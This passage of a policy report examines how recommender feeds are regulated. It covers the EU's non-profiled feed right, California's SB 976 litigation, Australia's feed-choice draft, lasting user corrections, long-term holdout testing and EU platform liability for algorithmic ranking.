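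The estimates for X mentioned earlier range from 1% to about a quarter of users. The highest comes from people who had signed up for a paid study and may not have been typical.

Figures from Facebook or Instagram before January 2026 would understate demand for a feed without profiling, because the apps kept switching people back to the profiled one. Suppose someone preferred the chronological feed but bothered to select it only one time in five. Meta's data would show them using the profiled feed 80% of the time, and an analyst could easily mistake that for a preference.

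The Dutch changes are a good way to measure the effect of persistence. Meta could compare how much time people spent in the chronological feed before and after 6 January, in the Netherlands and in Dutch-speaking Belgium, where users still had the old design. If use rose in the Netherlands and stayed flat in Belgium, the new design would probably account for most of the difference. Meta doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

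The right to a feed without profiling would have some value even if few people used it. If only 1% of Dutch Instagram users kept the non-profiled feed, that would be 82,000 people. Others might want it only for a few weeks before an election. But with so few users, the right would do little for public debate as a whole, which was a large part of Bits of Freedom's case.

### Is a chronological feed what people want?

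Bits of Freedom argues that people should be able to choose a feed without profiling, not that profiled feeds are bad in themselves. In the Netherlands, the alternative is a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts, which is easy to understand and suits people who mainly want to hear from friends. But it favours accounts that post often, and in the experiments described earlier, people spent less time on such feeds and did not become noticeably less polarised.

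It is also a crude alternative for someone who likes discovering new things but doesn't want a company to study their behaviour. A person who wants local news, cycling videos and nothing about diets can't get that from either feed. A feed based on stated interests might suit them much better, but it would satisfy Article 38 only if it doesn't count as profiling.

The DSA takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, especially to analyse or predict their interests, preferences or behaviour. A list of a person's interests is personal data, and a computer would process it, but it is harder to say whether the system evaluates the person or merely does what they asked.

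EU data protection authorities addressed part of this in 2018 guidance. They read "evaluating" as involving some assessment or judgement about a person, and noted that simply sorting people by known characteristics, such as age, isn't necessarily profiling. The Dutch case supports this reading, since both sides treated a chronological feed as non-profiled even though it depends on personal data, namely the list of accounts a user follows.

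No court appears to have decided how the definition applies to stated interests, so the last column below is only a reading of it.

| Feed | What the system uses about the person | Profiling? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest posts from followed accounts | The accounts they follow | No |
| Newest posts on topics they ticked | The topics they ticked | Probably not |
| Posts that a language model matches to a typed request | The request | Probably not, if it uses nothing else |
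| Instagram's Your Algorithm | Topics inferred from behaviour, plus the user's edits | Yes |
| CTRL-Rec or Shape Your Feed | The request and predicted engagement | Yes |

The typed request is the hardest case. A model that checks whether a post is about cycling evaluates the post, but if it infers that a cyclist would probably also like camping, it predicts something about the person. Shape Your Feed does this when it adds related interests to a profile. Coimisiún na Meán's plain-language definition, personalising content "based on patterns in a person's data or behaviour", would cover the camping posts but probably not the cycling ones.

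A regulator could check this fairly simply by comparing the feeds of two people who follow the same accounts and type the same request. The feeds should be the same, apart from obvious differences such as language. If one person gets calm cycling videos and the other gets crashes, the system must be using other data about them. Without such a check, a platform could label a feed "your interests" and still rank it by predicted engagement.

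The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has also addressed feeds without profiling. In draft guidelines, the EDPB (2025) said that a platform should stop collecting and processing personal data to profile the user while the non-profiled option is active. It also wants platforms to present both options equally and not nudge people towards the profiled one. Meta objected that neither the DSA nor the GDPR contains these requirements.

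Article 38 requires only an option "not based on profiling", which could refer to the feed alone. On that reading, Meta could keep profiling someone while they use the chronological feed, then use that profile if they switched back. The board's reading would give users more privacy, but their profiled feed might be out of date when they returned to it.

Under the board's approach, a feed based on stated interests would have to work without a record of what the user watches. YouTube's American custom feeds depend on watch history, which European users have to turn off to avoid profiling.

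## Rules on defaults, lasting corrections and liability

Most people never open the settings, so a right to choose a non-profiled feed does nothing for them. Lawmakers have therefore begun to regulate what a platform does when the user hasn't chosen anything.

The European Commission relied on this point in two preliminary findings under the DSA. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission thought TikTok's existing screen-time tools did little because users can easily dismiss them, and that its parental controls were ineffective because they take time and skill to set up.

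The Commission provisionally reached similar conclusions about Meta in July. SCL's *European Commission finds Instagram and Facebook’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to turn off infinite scroll and autoplay by default and make its recommender system less focused on engagement. Meta can still contest these views before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine. The demand about the recommender system is vague enough that X, if it faced the same demand, could lower the weight on a reply from 5 to 4.9 and truthfully call its feed less engagement-oriented.

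Five other approaches differ mainly in what they do for someone who never touches a setting:

| Approach | What that person gets | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 976 | No personalised feed, if under 18 | Enforceable, under appeal |
| *Better Feeds* | A ranking designed for long-term value | Recommendations |
| Australia's "My Feed, My Way" | A prompt to choose a feed | Draft law |
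| Lasting corrections | No change | Voluntary EU guidelines, for minors only |
| EU liability rules | No direct change, but platforms have more reason to let users choose | Binding court ruling |

### No personalised feed for minors

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out the main terms of California's 2024 Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976). The Act defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or orders users' posts based on information provided by the user or otherwise associated with the user or their device. A company may not show such a feed to someone it knows is a minor without verifiable parental consent. Once a parent agrees, the limit is one hour a day unless the parent changes it.

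This definition is broader than the EU's definition of profiling, because it covers anything the user provides, whether or not the system evaluates the person. It would even cover a list of followed accounts, but the law makes an exception for creators whose posts the user "expressly and unambiguously" requested, and for requests to block, prioritise or deprioritise media.

It is unclear whether the exception covers a 15-year-old's typed request for "more cycling, fewer diets", since it mentions specific media and creators but not subjects. New York and other states, which support California in the case, told the court that platforms may recommend anything that responds to a user's affirmative conduct. If that is right, teenagers could get a feed based on typed requests without asking a parent, as long as the system didn't also use their viewing history.

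Meta, TikTok and Google argued that the First Amendment protects their feeds as the companies' own speech. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block SB 976 because he thought they were unlikely to win. Each company had described its feed's message as roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that such a feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows someone cat videos because it thinks they will find them interesting, not because its board thinks cats are good. When it bans hate speech, by contrast, it makes a moral judgment about content, which SB 976 still allows.

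A mirror is an imperfect comparison because feeds reflect the companies' goals as well as their users' habits. The companies choose the weights, and in the earlier example with X's weights, lowering the weight on replies was enough to move the political taunt from first place to last. Davila accepted that people at the companies had decided to maximise engagement, but he didn't think this decision expressed anything. That seems reasonable, since wanting people to stay longer isn't an opinion about what they watch.

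*A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) makes the strongest legal case against the ruling. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the moderation choices in Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds as protected expression. It did not decide whether feeds that respond "solely" to users' behaviour are protected too, and Davila relied on that gap. But Calvert points out that the actual feeds combine moderation and personalisation, so they don't respond solely to behaviour.

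Davila answered that the two processes can be separated. The usual ranking formula partly supports him, since a platform could drop the terms that predict the user's behaviour and keep the one that predicts whether a post breaks the rules. But the feed would then be very different. According to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026), Meta says the law would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" to minors.

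Calvert also objects that the law makes it harder for teenagers to find lawful posts they want to see. Davila noted that they can still search. But YouTube has 20 billion videos, and search mostly helps people who already know what they are looking for. A teenager who would love videos about restoring old clocks may never think to search for them.

The companies have appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Later in August Davila refused to suspend the law during the appeal, because the companies hadn't shown that complying would cause irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). California can therefore enforce these provisions for now. From January 2027 companies must also check whether their Californian users are adults (Rijo, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after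 court loss*, 2026). Earlier rulings still block other parts of the law, including its limits on notifications and a default that would hide like counts.

California has since passed a stricter law for children under 16, AB 1709, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. CalMatters explains that companies must either stop offering these children "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay or keep the children off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *A.B. 1709* (2026) that this amounts to a ban on social media for under-16s. That will depend on which option companies choose. Meta had already agreed to similar changes as part of an $18 billion settlement with US states, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026). Even so, Meta, TikTok and Google sued on 4 November. Smalley's *Social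 media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids* (2026) reports that they think parents, not the state, should make these decisions.

### A better default, and how to test it

A default feed can change and still be personalised. Moehring and colleagues call the choice between today's feeds and chronological ones a false choice, because platforms can optimise a personalised ranking for something other than short-term engagement.

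*Better Feeds* recommends that platforms give minors a default ranking designed for long-term value. If a platform doesn't know enough to do this, it should use a non-personalised feed. Outside the United States, the guidance recommends the same default for adults. It also recommends that all users be able to choose between several recommender systems and say what kinds of items they want to see or block, and that platforms be required to honour those preferences.

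YouTube's accounts for teenagers give some idea of what such a default could look like. *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix* (Angus, Burgess and Third, 2026) describes how YouTube worked with outside experts to limit videos that are harmless one at a time but may do damage in large numbers, such as make-up videos shown to girls. The system ranks low-quality videos of this kind lower and spreads them out. Teenagers don't have to find a setting or even realise they have a problem.

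To find out whether a default like this serves people over the long term, *Better Feeds* relies on holdout tests. An ordinary A/B test usually measures one change for a week or two, while a holdout test measures the combined effect of a year's changes. It works like this:

1. The platform randomly selects a group of users, say 1%, before the year's changes begin.
2. These users keep the old design for at least 12 months, while everyone else gets each change as it launches.
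3. Analysts compare the groups throughout the year, counting everyone who was there at the start.
4. The platform publishes the overall results, and an independent auditor checks them.

The results below are invented.

| Measure | Held-out users | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes a day in the first month | 40 | 41 |
| Minutes a day in the twelfth month | 40 | 38 |
| Still using the app after a year | 90% | 88% |
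| Say their time on the app is worthwhile | 60% | 54% |

The new design would have done better in a short test. But after a year, people with that design use the app less, are more likely to have left, and have a lower opinion of the time they spend on it.

The held-out group has to be large enough to detect such differences. With 10,000 people in it, chance would typically move the 90% figure by no more than 0.6 percentage points either way. With 1,000, chance could move the figure by almost 2 points, as much as the difference in the table.

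Counting people who have left is just as important. Suppose one user spends 20 minutes a day on the app and another spends 60, for an average of 40. If the first user quits, the average among remaining users rises to 60, even though total use has fallen from 80 minutes to 60. A company that counted only remaining users could mistake driving people away for success.

A serious limitation of holdout tests is that the held-out users see many of the same posts as everyone else. If a new ranking promotes angry posts and people start writing more of them, both groups see more anger in their feeds, and the comparison misses part of the harm. A platform could instead hold out a whole country, but countries differ in many other ways.

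It is also unclear what counts as long-term value, since neither retention nor survey answers measure it perfectly. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish the measures they use, so that outsiders can at least criticise them.

In the United States, Davila's reasoning might make a law of this kind harder to defend than SB 976. He found no expression in feeds that only predict what people will watch. A ranking that promotes what a company considers worthwhile involves more judgment about content, so the company would have a better claim that the ranking is speech. A state could therefore find it easier to ban personalised feeds than to require feeds that promote worthwhile content.

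For now, *Better Feeds* has no legal force, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute also offers a model law for legislators. Between 2023 and 2024, legislators in 35 states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms, and more than a dozen became law.

### Australia's off switch

On 8 September 2026, Australia's government published a draft Digital Duty of Care law. It includes an initiative, described in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), that would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. Users could keep personalised recommendations or see only the friends and creators they follow. The choice would be for people aged 16 and over, since Australia already bars younger children from social media. Breaking the law could cost a company up to A$109.2 million.

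A prompt has the advantage of reaching people who don't know that a setting exists, and many YouTube viewers had never heard of "Not interested". But it matters a great deal what happens to people who close the prompt without reading it. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred the algorithmic feed to be off unless users turn it on.

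The New Daily (2026) reports that the prompts would appear from time to time. Repeated prompts could be useful because people's preferences change. They could also wear people down, as Meta's resets did in the Netherlands, especially if a platform asks people to reconsider only after they have turned recommendations off. The final law could prevent this by requiring platforms to prompt users equally often and in the same words, whether they have recommendations on or off.

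Angus and colleagues support more user control but think an on-off switch is the wrong kind. There is no single algorithm to turn off, because platforms also use algorithms to catch spam, enforce their rules and place adverts. Even a chronological feed follows rules about what to include. A switch would let users choose between two feeds designed by the platform, rather than name the sources they value most or change the goals of the ranking.

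Reviglio and Fabbri, in *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, suggest replacing the on/off switch with a simple setting that lets users choose what percentage of their feed is personalised. Someone who chose 30% would get six personalised posts in every 20, and the other 14 might come from accounts they follow. That would suit people who want to discover a few new things without having their whole feed personalised. They still couldn't choose what the personalised posts were about.

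The draft also requires "user empowerment tools" but doesn't yet specify them, so the government could still require something better than a switch. The government planned to introduce the law in Parliament before the end of 2026. Opposition leader Angus Taylor's warning against censoring speech online is more relevant to the parts of the law that deal with harmful content, because a choice of feed doesn't remove any posts.

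### Making a correction last

Defaults can't cover every case, and people who correct their feeds often find that the correction fades. Trattner gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The friend's results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing material about the illness.

Suppose this person pauses the subject on 1 June for 30 days. The system estimates their interest in it on a scale from 0 to 1, and recommends posts about it when the estimate is above 0.5. The request lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.2. After that, each time the person opens something about the illness, the estimate moves a quarter of the way towards 1. (These rules are invented.)

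| Date | What happens | Estimate | If the request is only a signal | If the pause is binding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June | The user asks for a pause | 0.20 | Hidden | Hidden |
| 8 June | They open an article a relative sent | 0.40 | Hidden | Hidden |
| 15 June | They watch a video about a new treatment | 0.55 | Shown | Hidden |
| 1 July | The pause ends | 0.55 | Shown | Shown |

If the system treats a request for a month-long pause as one more signal, two clicks are enough to cancel it halfway through. Trattner argues that a pause should last as long as the platform said it would, unless the user deliberately ends it. Platforms could still adjust their response to a softer request, such as "show less", based on later behaviour, provided they make this clear. He also wants platforms to explain what will replace the paused content.

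The last row shows that a binding pause doesn't settle what happens when it ends. The system kept learning during the pause, so the illness returns to the feed as soon as the month is over. If the system had ignored those two clicks, the estimate would still be 0.20 and the subject would stay hidden, although the user asked for only 30 days. Asking the user on 1 July would be better than guessing.

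Strict corrections also have drawbacks. A classifier has to decide which posts are about the illness. If the feed would have shown five a day and the classifier recognises 90% of them, the user will still see 15 over the month. The classifier will also hide some unrelated posts by mistake. Someone who excludes a subject indefinitely could miss news that matters to them, such as a drug recall. Trattner would limit this risk by applying the pause only to unsolicited recommendations, leaving followed accounts and search results unchanged.

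Trattner reports that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent feed resets, and feedback with "swift, direct and lasting effects". The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when it assesses whether platforms protect minors as the DSA requires. Adults have to rely on Article 27 of the DSA. Reviglio and Fabbri observe that platforms read this article narrowly, as a duty to make existing options accessible rather than to create new ones, which would mean that a platform with fewer controls has fewer obligations.

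The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which may deal with unfair personalisation. Trattner sees it as a chance to give adults stronger rights to correct their feeds. The Act could include a rule like China's, which already requires platforms to let users select or remove the tags that describe their inferred interests. Reviglio and Fabbri describe how Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, divides "food delicacies" into narrower interests, such as trying restaurants and buying ingredients, and lets users set how much each one counts. But a right to edit tags wouldn't determine how long platforms must honour an edit.

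Regulators could test whether corrections last by using automated accounts, as Kaplan's team did on TikTok. They would pause a subject, open a few related posts and record whether the subject returned before the pause ended. This would show whether the platform keeps its promise, but it wouldn't measure the effect on users' happiness or health.

### When ranking makes a platform liable

Liability rules can make it risky for platforms not to offer users control, though they don't require it. In the EU, a service that stores other people's posts is generally not liable for illegal ones if it doesn't know about them and removes them promptly once it does. The law firm De Bandt explains that this exemption, now in Article 6 of the DSA, covers only services that play a neutral role. A service loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the posts or control over them.

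On 16 June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on when an algorithm gives a service control over user uploads, which can remove its hosting exemption from liability. According to Dreyfus (2026), the exemption can still cover technical processing that merely makes information easier to access. But a service may be exercising control if it uses an algorithm to determine, in its own interests, which information to distribute, under what conditions and in what order. Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026) notes that a service can't keep the exemption merely because the information came from users.

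That description seems to fit nearly every large feed. Linklaters, another law firm, thinks a platform may now lose the exemption if it uses any automatic recommender system, though it is unclear how much sorting and indexing the court would still allow. EFF's *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026) argues that the court stretched the meaning of control too far. The case was about relaying drivers' alerts about roadside checks, not ranking posts on a social network. If platforms become liable for whatever they rank, they may remove lawful posts to be safe.

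Losing the exemption takes away a defence that platforms have depended on for more than two decades. It doesn't make a platform liable for every illegal post, because a court still has to find that the platform broke some other law.

A court in Frankfurt applied the new test to Meta on 16 September. Hof reports that the case concerned scam content impersonating a financial education platform. The court found that Meta's advertising auctions and feed algorithms gave it control over what was distributed, so Meta could not rely on the defence that it hadn't known about a particular scam. The court ordered Meta to stop the infringements and provide information about them, and held it liable for damages.

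The court also said its reasoning wouldn't remove the exemption from every social network. It distinguished Meta from services that "essentially leave the selection of displayed content to their users", such as traditional forums. It thought purely chronological feeds would probably qualify as well, and gave Mastodon and Bluesky as examples, overlooking Bluesky's many algorithmic feeds.

Because of that mistake, the court never considered whether a user who picks someone else's algorithm has made the selection. Hof argues, sensibly, that they have, since a feed's use of an algorithm doesn't cancel the user's choice of that feed. The court also didn't decide how to treat a service like Bluesky that offers its own recommendations beside independent feeds, or whether Meta would regain the exemption for users who switch to a chronological feed.

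Courts would find blended rankings even harder to judge. If someone types a request on Facebook and the system combines it with predicted engagement, both the user and Meta have influenced the order of posts. A court would need to know how much weight the request and the prediction each had, which Meta doesn't publish. A platform that wanted to rely on its users' choices as a defense might have to disclose its weights or offer a feed that follows the request alone.

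This gives platforms a reason to offer real control, but also to offer a token version and then blame users for what they see. Courts should be wary of that, particularly with adverts, because a person who follows only friends can still see a fraudulent advert that the platform's auction placed in their feed.

Meta now has to defend its ranking with different arguments in California, where it says its feeds express its own editorial judgment, and in Frankfurt, where it sought the protection given to neutral hosts. The courts rejected both arguments. Their rulings are compatible because a company can control what people see without expressing a view about it.
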